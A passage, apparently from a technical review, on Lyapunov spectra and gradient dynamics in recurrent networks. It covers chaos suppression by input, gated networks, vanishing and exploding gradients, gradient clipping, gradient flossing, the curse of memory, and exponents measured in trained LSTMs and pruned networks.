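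For the long-run spectra, the largest differences were below 0.018, well within the estimated uncertainties of 0.055 to 0.131. These uncertainties are too large to test the top of the spectrum, because fewer than 10% of the exponents are positive. Wang and Dai fixed their original prediction for $g = 2.5$ before running the simulations, but made a refined calculation after they knew the results. The refined calculation matched the fraction of positive exponents, their sum and the attractor dimension to within 3%.

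AI models did much of the work on both preprints. GPT-6 Astra produced Clark's initial derivation in 100 minutes, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all his code, including the simulations. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol assisted Wang and Dai. Clark's initial version relied on the same determinant theorem and the same kind of random-matrix equation that Wang and Dai use, so the two results support each other less than unrelated derivations would. The simulations are stronger evidence because the QR algorithm depends on neither the theorem nor the equation.

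### How input suppresses chaos

All these networks run without input. A fluctuating input can make a chaotic network stable without changing its weights, because it drives units towards saturation, where their slopes are smaller. Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster analysed this for discrete-time networks driven by noise.

The effect is easy to calculate with their formula. Suppose every unit of the $\delta = 1$ network receives independent Gaussian noise at each step, and both copies of the network receive the same noise. The noise variance adds to $q$, which changes the distribution of activity and therefore the slopes. The result for $g = 2$ is as follows.

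| Standard deviation of the noise | Largest exponent per step | Fate of a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 | doubles in 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.046 | doubles in 15 steps |
| 1.28 | 0 | neither grows nor decays on average |
| 2 | −0.115 | halves in 6.0 steps |

At the crossing, the noise is about 0.8 times as large as the fluctuations each unit receives from the rest of the network. The calculation assumes independent noise, but a word in a text changes the input to many units in a correlated way, so the threshold for a language model could be quite different.

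Another cause is that fluctuating input makes the slopes change faster, so a direction that happens to be growing keeps growing for less time. Wang and Dai isolated this effect by replaying random slope histories at three times their normal speed without changing the leak. This left the distribution of Jacobians at any one moment and the average exponent unchanged, but with 4,096 units and $g = 1.3$, the mean number of positive exponents fell from 10.0 to 2.5. One could not detect this difference from the step Jacobians without knowing their order.

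For networks driven by white noise, Jannis Schuecker, Sven Goedeke and Moritz Helias showed in 2018 that the second effect moves the transition to chaos to much stronger coupling than one would predict from the stability of individual Jacobians. Between these two coupling strengths, perturbations can grow locally but die out in the long run, and the network's memory for input sequences is best. Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky found in 2010 that periodic input can also eliminate chaos, and that the amplitude needed depends on the input's frequency and is smallest at an intermediate frequency.

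Engelken and colleagues extended these results to the whole Lyapunov spectrum. As they increased the strength of white-noise input, the exponents moved closer to −1, and the entropy rate and the attractor dimension fell. The attractor dimension describes activity under one given input sequence, so activity across different inputs may still fill many dimensions.

### How gates create slow directions

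A plain tanh network has few ways to hold information for long without careful tuning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues added two gates to the 1988 model. The update gate, with values between 0 and 1, multiplies the rate at which a unit changes, and the output gate multiplies the signal the unit sends. Each gate depends on the network's activity through its own random weights.

If no other unit acts on it, a unit with an update gate at 0.45 relaxes with a half-life of 1.5 time constants. At 0.0025 the half-life is about 280 time constants. A gate reaches such small values when it is sensitive enough to behave like a switch, so that a slightly negative input almost closes it. As the gates become more sensitive, a finite fraction of the Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore gathers near zero. In simulations with 2,000 units, the leading Lyapunov exponents also moved towards zero, so the slow directions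 persist in the long run.

Slow directions alone do not stop chaos, because other directions may still grow. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a range of coupling strengths in which switch-like update gates also suppress the growing directions. Without biases and with output gates fixed at one half, chaos ordinarily begins at a coupling strength of 2, because each unit sends only half its signal. In the limit of perfectly switch-like gates, the network is instead marginally stable from 2 to about 6.2, meaning that its largest rates are zero. A tanh network would need precisely chosen weights to achieve this.

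They tested this with a sensitive but not perfect gate at a coupling strength of 3. An input applied for 10 time constants along a slow direction left a trace that lasted far longer than one time constant, while an input along other directions soon faded. The state was still technically unstable, so the trace would eventually be lost.

Making the output gate more sensitive raises the exponents and the attractor dimension. It can also produce a second kind of transition, at coupling strengths between about 1.63 and 2, in which chaotic activity appears suddenly while the silent state remains stable. In finite networks this chaos is transient, and it lasts longer in larger networks. Near this transition, a constant input can push a quiet network into strong chaos, so input does not always suppress chaos in gated networks.

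### From random to trained weights

Some of these mechanisms do not depend on the weights being random. Saturated units have small slopes in any tanh network, and nearly closed update gates preserve the state in both random and trained networks.

The formulas for the spectrum depend on random weights because the cavity argument requires a unit's weights to be independent of the other units' activity, whereas training adjusts the weights in response to that activity. Clark expects his method to extend to networks with several populations of units, correlations between reciprocal weights, or an added low-rank component, which affects only a few directions of activity. These extensions would cover some structure that resembles the effects of training, but not weights adjusted to the network's own activity. Engelken and colleagues note that the symmetry of the spectrum also may not survive training,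 because reversing the sign of every trained weight can produce a network that behaves very differently.

A single number such as $g$ also cannot summarise trained weights. One can always calculate $g$ from the variance of the weights, but very different matrices can have the same value. For example, a Gaussian matrix, an orthogonal matrix and a delay line with link weight 1 can all have $g$ equal to 1 or very close to it. In a discrete tanh network at rest, half of the Gaussian matrix's exponents are below −0.35, the orthogonal matrix's exponents are all exactly zero, and the delay line's are all minus infinity.

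Randomly permuting the entries of a trained weight matrix destroys their learned arrangement but leaves $g$ unchanged. If the Lyapunov spectrum under the same inputs barely changes, the size of the weights explains most of it.

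## Vanishing and exploding gradients

Training a recurrent network requires working out how each weight contributed to errors that may appear many steps later. The standard method, backpropagation through time, uses the same step Jacobians that carry perturbations forwards. If a perturbation dies out within 100 steps, the gradient that would connect an error to its cause 100 steps earlier dies out too.

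### Backpropagation through time

Suppose that a loss $L_t$ depends on the state $h_t$, and let the column vector $p_t$ hold its derivatives with respect to the components of that state. A small change $u_k$ at an earlier step $k$ changes $h_t$ by $T_{t,k}u_k$, where $T_{t,k} = J_t J_{t-1}\cdots J_{k+1}$ is the Jacobian product between the two steps. The loss then changes by

$$p_t^{\top}\,(T_{t,k}\,u_k) = (T_{t,k}^{\top}\,p_t)^{\top}\,u_k.$$

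Both sides are the same number. The left side carries the perturbation forwards and then measures its effect on the loss. The right side carries the derivatives backwards, and the vector in its brackets is the gradient with respect to the earlier state:

$$p_k = T_{t,k}^{\top}\,p_t = J_{k+1}^{\top}\cdots J_{t-1}^{\top}J_t^{\top}\,p_t.$$

Training uses the backward pass because a single pass covers all perturbations, whereas the forward calculation needs a separate run for each one. If every step has its own loss, the backward pass adds the derivatives of each step's loss when it reaches that step.

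A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the factors that stretch or shrink perturbations also stretch or shrink gradients. If the Jacobian product turns a direction $r$ into $\sigma$ times a direction $l$, its transpose turns $l$ into $\sigma$ times $r$. Gradients can therefore also grow transiently. With the Jacobian from the third section (0.9 on the diagonal and 10 above it), both exponents are negative, but a loss that depends on the first component gives a gradient 38.7 times as large ten steps earlier. If the loss depends on the second component instead, the gradient shrinks at every step.

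Scaling a gradient by 0.9 at every step leaves 0.00003 of it after 100 steps, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times larger. The corresponding Lyapunov exponents are −0.105 and 0.095.

The weights act at every step, so their gradient is a sum over all the steps at which they could have influenced the loss:

$$\frac{dL_t}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(\frac{\partial^{+}h_k}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} T_{t,k}^{\top}\,p_t.$$

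The symbol $\partial^{+}$ marks the immediate effect of the weights at step $k$, with the previous state held fixed. When gradients vanish, the terms from distant steps shrink toward zero, but the whole sum need not. If all immediate effects are equal and each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, influences from at least 20 steps back contribute 12% of the total, and those from at least 100 steps back contribute 0.003%. Training continues, but it responds almost entirely to recent inputs.

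Lyapunov exponents also give only limited information about training because the gradient is a sum over many time lags. Engelken (2023) points out in *Gradient Flossing* that this sum contains Jacobian products of every length, while the exponent describes only the longest. Trained networks also often rely on transients, which the long-run average leaves out. For a task with a delay of 50 steps, the singular values of the 50-step Jacobian product matter more than their limit over many steps.

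### Remembering one bit in noise

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) set out three requirements for a network to remember a single bit. It must hold the bit for as long as necessary, keep irrelevant inputs from erasing it, and be trainable in a reasonable time. They argue that a network that meets the first two requirements will fail the third when the delay is long enough.

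The smallest test in "Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult" used one tanh unit with recurrent weight $w$. The unit had to finish each sequence near 0.8 or −0.8, depending on its class. Training could adjust the first three inputs, and all later inputs were Gaussian noise. If $w$ exceeds 1, the unit has one positive and one negative resting state, and small inputs cannot change its sign however long they last. With a larger $w$, the unit can tolerate larger noise. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight small. Training became extremely difficult as the sequences got longer, even when the weight started at 1.25 and only the three inputs had to be learned.

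The derivative at the resting state explains this. At $w = 1.25$ the unit rests at ±0.71, where each step multiplies the gradient by 0.62. After the 17 noisy steps of the short task, a fraction of 0.0003 of the gradient remains, ignoring the effect of the noise. At $w = 2$ the memory is more robust, but each step multiplies the gradient by 0.166, and the remaining fraction is about $6 \times 10^{-14}$.

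Bengio and colleagues generalise the argument to hyperbolic attractors, which they define as sets of states where every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is below 1 in magnitude. In an inner part of the basin of attraction, inputs below a bound cannot dislodge the state, but the derivatives with respect to earlier states vanish exponentially. In the rest of the basin, uncertainty about the state grows, so noise can move the network into a different basin and erase the bit.

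This result does not apply to a unit that simply adds up its inputs, with a factor of exactly 1 per step, because it has no hyperbolic attractor. Its gradient does not decay, but noise accumulates in its state. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.2, the accumulated error after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 4.5, which would obscure a stored value of 0.8. The network therefore needs a way to keep out irrelevant inputs, such as the gates of an LSTM.

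### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, looked for conditions on the recurrent matrix $V$ under which gradients vanish or explode. In a linear network the step Jacobian is always $V$, so whether gradients grow or shrink in the long run depends on its spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In a nonlinear network the Jacobian also depends on the slopes of the activation function. If no slope exceeds $\gamma$, each step can multiply the size of a gradient by at most $\gamma\sigma_1(V)$, where $\sigma_1(V)$ is the largest singular value of $V$. If this bound is below 1, the long-term parts of the gradient must vanish. Since $\gamma$ is 1 for tanh and ¼ for the sigmoid, this happens whenever $\sigma_1(V)$ is below 1 in a tanh network or below 4 in a sigmoid network.

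| Condition | Vanishing of long-term gradients | Explosion of long-term gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network, $\rho < 1$ | Certain | Impossible |
| Linear network, $\rho > 1$ | Possible in some directions | Possible, but not certain |
| Nonlinear network, $\sigma_1(V) < 1/\gamma$ | Certain | Impossible |
| Nonlinear network, $\sigma_1(V) > 1/\gamma$ | Possible | Possible |

A small matrix thus guarantees that gradients vanish, but explosion requires a large matrix and can fail to occur even with one. PyTorch's default weights, with $g = 0.58$, have a largest singular value of about 1.15 in a big network, so the third row does not apply. Gradients still vanish, because the largest exponent at rest is −0.55. Saturating inputs can also make gradients vanish when $V$ is much larger.

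The 2012 preprint, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), states the nonlinear condition with the largest eigenvalue in place of the largest singular value. Pascanu and colleagues corrected this in the published version, and the difference is more than a technicality. Consider two tanh units with

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are zero, and without saturation every perturbation disappears after two steps. If the inputs keep the second unit saturated and the first near zero, however, the slopes are 0 and 1 and the step Jacobian is

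$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has an eigenvalue of 2, so gradients double at every step. The singular-value condition does not wrongly rule out explosion here, because $\sigma_1(V)$ is 4. Later accounts also contain errors. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the singular-value condition correctly but claims that $\rho < 1$ prevents both vanishing and explosion in the linear case.

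### Basin boundaries and gradient clipping

Gradients can explode even in a network that always settles into an attractor. Pascanu and colleagues argue that crossing a boundary between two basins of attraction is enough to cause this, because a tiny change in a weight or state then sends the network to a different attractor. Kenji Doya had earlier attributed explosions to bifurcations, points at which a small change in the weights creates or destroys an attractor. Pascanu and colleagues show that a bifurcation is not necessary for an explosion, and that it is not sufficient either, because it may happen in a part of state space that the network never visits.

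The unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ shows how large such a gradient can be. If it starts at $10^{-6}$, just above the boundary at zero, the derivative of its current state with respect to its starting state nearly doubles at each step and peaks at about 370,000 after 19 steps. As the unit saturates, the derivative falls to about 0.02 by step 30. The long-run exponent is −1.79 and does not reflect this peak.

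Exploding gradients also make the loss surface steep and sharply curved. In a linear unit without input, $h_t = h_0 w^t$, so the first derivative with respect to $w$ is $t h_0 w^{t-1}$ and the second is $t(t-1)h_0 w^{t-2}$. For $h_0 = 1$, $w = 1.1$ and $t = 50$, these are about 5,300 and 240,000. Pascanu and colleagues describe a steep wall in the loss surface, where an ordinary gradient step moves the weights far away, often out of a region that training took a long time to find.

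Their remedy, gradient clipping, rescales any gradient $\hat g$ whose length exceeds a threshold:

$$\hat g \leftarrow \text{threshold}\times\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|}.$$

"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" suggests choosing the clipping threshold from the average gradient norm over many updates, and reports that training was not very sensitive to it. Clipping keeps the gradient's direction, so it limits the size of the update but does not restore the contributions that the exploding ones overwhelm. For example, if a gradient has a long-term contribution of 14,000 and a perpendicular short-term contribution of 1, clipping its norm to 1 reduces the short-term contribution to about 0.00007. Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients.

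### Chaotic networks

*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2022) connects the gradient to the network's long-run behavior. Its theorems cover standard recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and piecewise-linear networks.

| Long-run behavior | Jacobian product | Gradient with respect to the weights |
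|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed point or cycle | Vanishes exponentially | Stays bounded |
| Quasi-periodic motion | May grow or shrink, but not exponentially | May diverge |
| Chaotic attractor | Grows exponentially for almost every starting state | Diverges |

Quasi-periodic motion combines rhythms whose frequencies have no common measure, so it never repeats exactly, but nearby states separate only linearly.

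The statements about Jacobian products follow from the definition of the exponent. On a stable cycle, the product repeats the same block of Jacobians, and stability means the block's spectral radius is below 1. On a chaotic attractor, the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, divided by the number of steps, converges to a positive $\lambda_1$, so the singular value grows without limit. Oseledets' theorem extends this to almost every starting state in the basin. The statement about weights needs further argument because terms in the gradient's sum could cancel.

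Lyapunov exponents are limits for infinitely long sequences, so we cannot tell from a positive exponent alone how severely gradients will explode in a particular training run. At $\lambda_1 = 0.05$, the gradient grows about 12-fold over 50 steps, which clipping can easily handle, but over 1,000 steps it grows by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

The theorems imply that a network cannot faithfully imitate a chaotic system such as the weather without diverging gradients. The network must separate nearby states at the same rate as the original system, which requires a positive Lyapunov exponent when it runs freely, and a positive exponent makes the gradients diverge. Holding every exponent at or below zero, as in networks constrained to contract, keeps the gradients from diverging but makes chaos impossible. LSTMs can also become chaotic, and their gradients then diverge too.

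The dilemma does not rule out useful networks with bounded gradients. A network that labels or predicts a given text may never need to be chaotic, because the variety comes from the text. Mikhaeil and colleagues expect their results to matter for language too, but concede that it may not be immediately clear how to define a Lyapunov spectrum for it.

### Sparsely forced training

Mikhaeil and colleagues respond by changing the training procedure. Their network reads the observed variables $x_t$ out of its state $z_t$ through a matrix $B$. During training, they occasionally replace the state with one that fits the data:

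1. Estimate the largest exponent of the real system from the observed time series, once, before training.
2. Choose an interval of $\tau = \ln 2/\lambda_{\max}$ steps, the time in which a small error doubles.
3. Run the network and compute its prediction error at each step.
4. Every $\tau$ steps, after computing the error, set the state to $\tilde z_t = (B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}x_t$ and continue from there.

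The replacement depends only on the data, so no gradient passes through it. At the recommended interval, a gradient grows on average by a factor of 2 between two replacements. The formula works only if $B^{\top}B$ is invertible, which requires at least as many observed variables as state dimensions. With fewer, adding a small constant to the diagonal of $B^{\top}B$ makes it invertible, but the data still do not determine the state.

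They tested the method on the Lorenz system and on a forced Duffing oscillator, an externally driven chaotic system, with tanh, piecewise-linear and LSTM networks. Since no model can predict a chaotic trajectory for long, they compared the real and generated runs by their distributions over state space and their power spectra. The best intervals agreed well with the doubling time for all three kinds of network. An LSTM trained on the Lorenz system reproduced the attractor with an interval of 30 steps, but not with 5 or 200. Ordinary training with gradient clipping did much worse on both systems.

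The results were similar for temperature records from a weather station in Jena, Germany, and for recordings of electrical activity in the brain. After trends and yearly cycles were removed from the temperature records and noise was reduced, the estimated exponent was 0.016 per time step, which gives an interval of about 43 steps.

The method shortens the gradient's path and puts the network back on the observed trajectory, and either could explain the improvement. Cutting the data into windows of the best length but starting each window from zero or from the network's own last state destroyed performance, so shortening the gradient's path is not enough by itself. At an exponent of 0.016, a gradient grows only about 25-fold over 200 steps, so exploding gradients may not be the main reason long intervals work badly on the weather data. Mikhaeil and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved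 the problem.

### Holding singular values near 1

For tasks that require memory but not chaos, one can try to keep the singular values of the Jacobian product near 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did this in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) with a storage unit that carries its value and gradient from step to step with a factor of 1. They report learning across delays of more than 1,000 steps.

In a modern LSTM, the forget gate replaces the fixed factor. The gradient can also travel through the gates and the hidden vector. The original algorithm cuts off some of these paths, but full backpropagation includes them, so gradients can grow even with a forget gate of 0.99, as in the one-unit example in the second section.

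Another approach constrains the recurrent matrix $V$. An orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1, so a linear network that uses it preserves the norm of every gradient. A tanh network still loses gradient through its slopes. If all units stay at ±0.3, which is far from saturation, the slopes are 0.91 and only 0.00008 of the gradient norm is left after 100 steps. *Stabilizing Gradients for Deep Neural Networks via Efficient SVD Parameterization* (2018) describes a more flexible method that expresses $V$ through its singular value decomposition, so that training can control the singular values directly, but it doesn't control the slopes either.

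Dynamical isometry is the condition that all singular values of the Jacobian product are close to 1. This is stricter than preserving the average length of a gradient. A Gaussian matrix at $g = 1$ preserves the mean squared length over one step, but half of its exponents at rest are below −0.35, so half the directions shrink by a factor of around $10^{15}$ or more over 100 steps. An orthogonal matrix satisfies dynamical isometry at rest. Theorists use mean-field calculations to find initial weights that come close to isometry, but Engelken notes that these calculations are exact only for infinitely large networks and that training usually destroys the property.

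Pascanu and colleagues tried to preserve gradients during training with a penalty,

$$\Omega = \sum_k\left(\frac{\|J_{k+1}^{\top}p_{k+1}\|}{\|p_{k+1}\|}-1\right)^2,$$

which is zero when the backward signal keeps its length at every step. It acts only in the direction of the current error and leaves the other directions free. They warn that it can also make explosions more likely, because a network with slow decay tends to operate closer to the boundaries between basins.

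### Gradient flossing

Engelken applies a penalty to the Lyapunov exponents themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flossing}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^2.$$

Gradient flossing minimises a penalty that pushes the $k$ largest Lyapunov exponents towards zero, whether they start out positive or negative. The program runs the network on an input sequence, computes the exponents with the QR algorithm, differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights and updates them. The gradient of the penalty must itself pass through a long chain of Jacobians, but the QR steps avoid forming the ill-conditioned product, and a known formula gives the derivative of each factorisation.

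In tanh networks of 32 units, the penalty brought the largest Lyapunov exponent close to a target of −1, −0.5 or 0 in fewer than 100 updates. Positive targets did not seem to work. The penalty could also bring 16 or all 32 exponents close to zero.

Controlling several exponents matters because an error has to reach the weights in many directions at once. Engelken measures this by the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the $m$-th singular value. The same ratio limits the QR interval, and in the long run it grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda_1-\lambda_m}$ per step. With exponents of 0.05 and −0.50, it is about 60,000 after 20 steps. Reducing only $\lambda_1$ would prevent explosion but leave the error in the other direction too weak to use. In networks of 80 units, flossing the first 15 exponents lowered the condition number by a factor that grew exponentially with the number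 of steps, as expected when the gap between the exponents shrinks.

In the main experiments, Engelken trained tanh networks of 80 units, with Gaussian initial weights at $g = 1$, for up to 10,000 epochs on sequences of 300 steps. In the delayed copy task, the network had to output the number it had received $d$ steps earlier. Networks flossed for 500 epochs before training trained reliably at $d = 40$, whereas networks without flossing did not train reliably beyond $d = 20$. Engelken gives the number of flossed exponents for this task as 40 in the text and 75 in a figure caption.

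A harder task required the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs, one from $d/2$ and one from $d$ steps earlier, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Without flossing, accuracy fell to chance at $d = 40$ and beyond. Flossing before training let the networks handle longer delays, but accuracy was again at chance by $d = 70$. When Engelken paused training after 500 epochs to floss for another 500, the networks exceeded 80% accuracy at $d = 70$. On a third task, the XOR of three simultaneous inputs after a delay, flossing before training also helped but began to fail beyond $d = 60$, and flossing again during training allowed longer delays.

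The experiments set the exponents and then observe learning, so they are better evidence of causation than a correlation between exponents and validation loss in trained networks. They show that flossing makes long delays easier to learn. It is slightly less certain that the exponents themselves are responsible, since flossing changes both the recurrent and the input weights and may alter other properties, such as how far the units saturate. Engelken reports that penalising the spectral radius of the recurrent matrix or the individual step Jacobians did not produce the same improvement, so the improvement is unlikely to be a simple effect of weight size. A stronger control would floss towards −0.5 instead of zero for the same number of epochs, then train on the same tasks.

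Having more exponents near zero does not always help. Flossing throughout training could reduce performance, and Engelken suggests that carrying information over long times conflicts with the nonlinear computation a task requires. Longer delays needed more flossed exponents, partly because the tasks supply a new input at every step, so a delay of 70 steps means holding about 70 values at once in a network of 80 units. A task that stores one value for 70 steps might need only one slow direction. The experiments also use small networks and artificial data, and the time for each QR step grows with $Nk^2$, so flossing a large share of the spectrum takes a lot of compute in a big model.

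### Long memory makes weights sensitive

Even perfectly controlled Jacobians do not make long memories easy to learn. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, show this with a single linear unit,

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the recurrent weight (not an exponent) and lies between 0 and 1. No Jacobian product can exceed 1, so nothing explodes in the usual sense. But the same weight acts at every step, and the longer the memory, the more of these past effects are still present in the state. The derivative $s_t = dh_t/d\lambda$ obeys

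$$s_{t+1} = \lambda s_t + h_t,$$

so the unit's memory accumulates its inputs twice, first in $h_t$ and then in $s_t$. For independent inputs with variance 1, the mean squares are

$$\langle h_t^2\rangle = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \langle s_t^2\rangle = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Half-life in steps | Typical size of the state | Typical sensitivity to $\lambda$ | Sensitivity after both remedies below |
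|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 | 501 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 22 | 15,800 | 0.71 |

A memory ten times as long makes the state about 32 times as sensitive to the weight. Correlated inputs increase the sensitivity further. With an input that stays constant throughout a sequence, the sensitivity at $\lambda = 0.99$ is 10,000 instead of 501.

High sensitivity requires small training steps. Suppose the unit is trained to match the states of another unit with the same weight, and the loss is half the squared difference between their states. At the solution, the curvature of the loss equals $\langle s_t^2\rangle$, and gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. That limit is 0.008 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.000008 at $\lambda = 0.99$. A learning rate small enough for the unit with $\lambda = 0.99$ would leave the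 one with $\lambda = 0.9$ almost unchanged. Orthogonal matrices do not remove this difficulty, because they preserve gradients across time but the network's states may remain just as sensitive to changes in the matrix entries.

Zucchet and Orvieto call this the curse of memory. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, E and colleagues, 2020) had used the phrase for a different result, that in linear networks the number of units needed to approximate a target and the difficulty of training them grow exponentially with the target's memory.

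One remedy multiplies the inputs by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which keeps the size of the state constant. Another trains $\nu$ instead of $\lambda$, with $\lambda = e^{-e^{\nu}}$, so that equal changes in $\nu$ produce smaller changes in $\lambda$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Together, the two remedies give the nearly constant values in the last column of the table. These values apply only to independent inputs, and for the constant input at $\lambda = 0.99$ the sensitivity is still about 14.

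To test the argument in larger networks, Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear networks with 64 state dimensions to imitate random linear networks with 10. Some had a full recurrent matrix, and others were linear recurrent units, which used a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with both remedies. As the target network's memory grew, the linear recurrent units did much better than the networks with a full matrix, despite having a tenth as many parameters.

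The structure of the matrix explained more of this gap than the remedies did. Restricting the full matrix to small blocks along its diagonal produced most of the improvement. At the solution, full and diagonal networks had almost the same range of curvatures, so the diagonal form had concentrated the sensitivity in a few weights rather than removing it. The Adam optimiser, which adapts the learning rate for each weight, could then take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest. In a full matrix, each entry typically affects every eigenvalue, which spreads the sensitivity over all the weights and forces Adam to take small steps for all of them.

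Zucchet and Orvieto also measured gradients in untrained four-block networks on a next-token prediction task. Gradients grew with memory length in a plain diagonal network. In the linear recurrent unit, only the gradients for the angles of the complex weights grew, and in a GRU all gradients stayed constant. The GRU's forget gate passes through a sigmoid, which has a similar effect to training $\nu$ instead of $\lambda$, and its input gate scales down what enters a slow unit. Their theory assumes a linear, diagonal recurrence, so it only approximates gated networks. They found the approximation most accurate for units with slow decay.

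## Measured spectra of trained recurrent networks

Gradient flossing sets the exponents deliberately, but ordinary training also changes them as it reduces the loss. The change depends on the task and on whether the network was chaotic before training.

### Exponents and prediction error

Vogt and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs with 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, which has about 3.2 million characters. They drew 60 random combinations of learning rate and dropout (randomly silencing units during training), trained a network with each for 40 passes through the text, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. All 60 networks drew their starting weights from the same range. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero had a lower loss, while the overall shape of the spectrum was less closely related to loss. They had expected this because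 a single slowly decaying direction should be enough to carry a signal across many characters. They suggest that this direction also lets gradients reach further back, but say this remains to be verified.

Vogt and colleagues' other experiment trained 256-unit LSTMs on recordings of people walking, jumping and playing basketball or soccer. The networks predicted the next values of 20 measurements from sequences of 25 steps. This time the learning rate and dropout stayed fixed, and the range of the starting weights took 30 values between 0.05 and 0.5. A higher mean exponent now went with a lower loss. They attribute the difference to the data, since predicting 20 related signals should depend on many directions at once.

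Both results are correlations, and each comes from one task. A learning rate that trains the network badly could both raise the loss and lower the largest exponent, without either causing the other. The two experiments also varied different settings, so the contrast between the largest and the mean exponent may come from the settings rather than the data. Running both sweeps on both data sets would separate the effect of the settings from that of the data.

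In the character networks, the spectrum changed rapidly over the first few training passes. The squared difference between spectra from successive passes then shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of passes. Vogt and colleagues followed six of these networks through training in the 2022 journal version of their paper. The largest exponent generally rose as the loss fell, but the loss improved little more once that exponent exceeded about −0.5. The mean exponent tended to fall, and the loss again improved little once the mean was below about −4.

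The mean exponent settles quickly enough for the early prediction of performance that Vogt and colleagues propose, but the largest exponent, which tracked the loss on text, takes much longer.

The value of −0.5 implies that a perturbation halves every 1.4 characters and retains only 0.00005 of its size after 20. The network could then hardly use anything before the current word, which is hard to reconcile with what such networks do. The discrepancy probably arises because these exponents describe only the hidden vector. The cell vector can hold information far longer, as the second section showed.

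### Choosing pruned networks

Pruning removes many of a network's weights to save memory and computation. Finding the best way to prune normally requires training many candidates in full. Zheng and Shlizerman (2025), in *Hyperpruning*, shorten the search by comparing each candidate's whole spectrum with that of a trained, unpruned network:

1. Train every candidate in a pool for a few passes through the data and compute its spectrum after each pass.
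2. Reduce all the spectra to points in a plane with principal component analysis.
3. Discard the half of the pool that lies furthest from the unpruned network.
4. Generate new candidates based on the remaining ones, half as many as were discarded.
5. Repeat these steps several times, then train the remaining candidates in full and keep the best.

They applied this to word prediction and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model would be choosing among.

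| Network | Weights removed | Unpruned | Best earlier pruning method | Chosen by spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, two layers of 1,500 units | 67% | 72.4 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Recurrent highway network, 830 units | 53% | 61.8 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| LSTM variant with three layers | 55% | 63.3 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

A more informative comparison uses the same search algorithms but ranks candidates by their early loss. For the two-layer LSTM with 40 initial candidates, four algorithms reached average perplexities of 72.4 to 72.7 when ranking by loss and 69.9 to 70.7 when ranking by spectrum. Each average covers only three repetitions, and one 95% confidence interval is as wide as ±2.6. Reaching a validation perplexity of 72 took about 15 hours, compared with about 150 hours when candidates were fully trained one after another. Computing a spectrum from two text samples took 12 seconds, and one pass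 of training took 60 seconds.

The advantage depends on how one measures the distance between spectra. Zheng and Shlizerman tried six combinations of projection and distance. Three gave test perplexities between 69.9 and 70.5, but the other three gave 72.6 or higher, about the same as ranking by loss. They adopted the combination with the best result, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

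The printed formulas also contain errors. The LSTM Jacobian omits the cell vector, and the highway network's Jacobian uses the derivative of tanh for sigmoid gates. If the program follows these formulas, the spectra can still separate good candidates from bad ones, which is all the method needs, but they are not reliable decay rates. Taken as decay rates, the largest exponents of two pruned networks, −1.20 and −0.46, would mean half-lives of 0.6 and 1.5 words.

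Those two networks may also contradict the result from *War and Peace*. Zheng and Shlizerman use the label "Pruned 1" both for the network with −1.20 and for the better performer in an introductory example. If the label refers to the same network in both places, the network whose largest exponent was further from zero had the lower perplexity.

### Training networks that start out chaotic

In these LSTMs, training raised an exponent that was initially negative. A network that starts with strong random weights can instead have a positive exponent, and training then has to suppress the chaos, at least where it would disturb the output.

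Engelken and colleagues used FORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the weights while the network is running, to train random tanh networks with a coupling strength of 1.5 to produce a sine wave. The activity was chaotic before training. Afterwards the largest exponent and the entropy rate were zero, and the attractor dimension was 1. These values follow from the task. A network that sustains a stable oscillation on its own in continuous time must have one exponent of exactly zero, because a shift forwards or backwards along the cycle persists. All other perturbations shrink. The paper gives the network size as 50 units in the text and 200 in a figure caption.

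They also compared three training algorithms on a harder task, in which a pulse triggers an oscillation of changing frequency. The networks had 500 units, and the results are averages over ten networks. Backpropagation through time adjusts all the recurrent weights by gradient descent. FORCE keeps the random weights and adds only a rank-one matrix, which feeds the output back into the network. Full-FORCE trains every unit to follow a unit in a separate teacher network.

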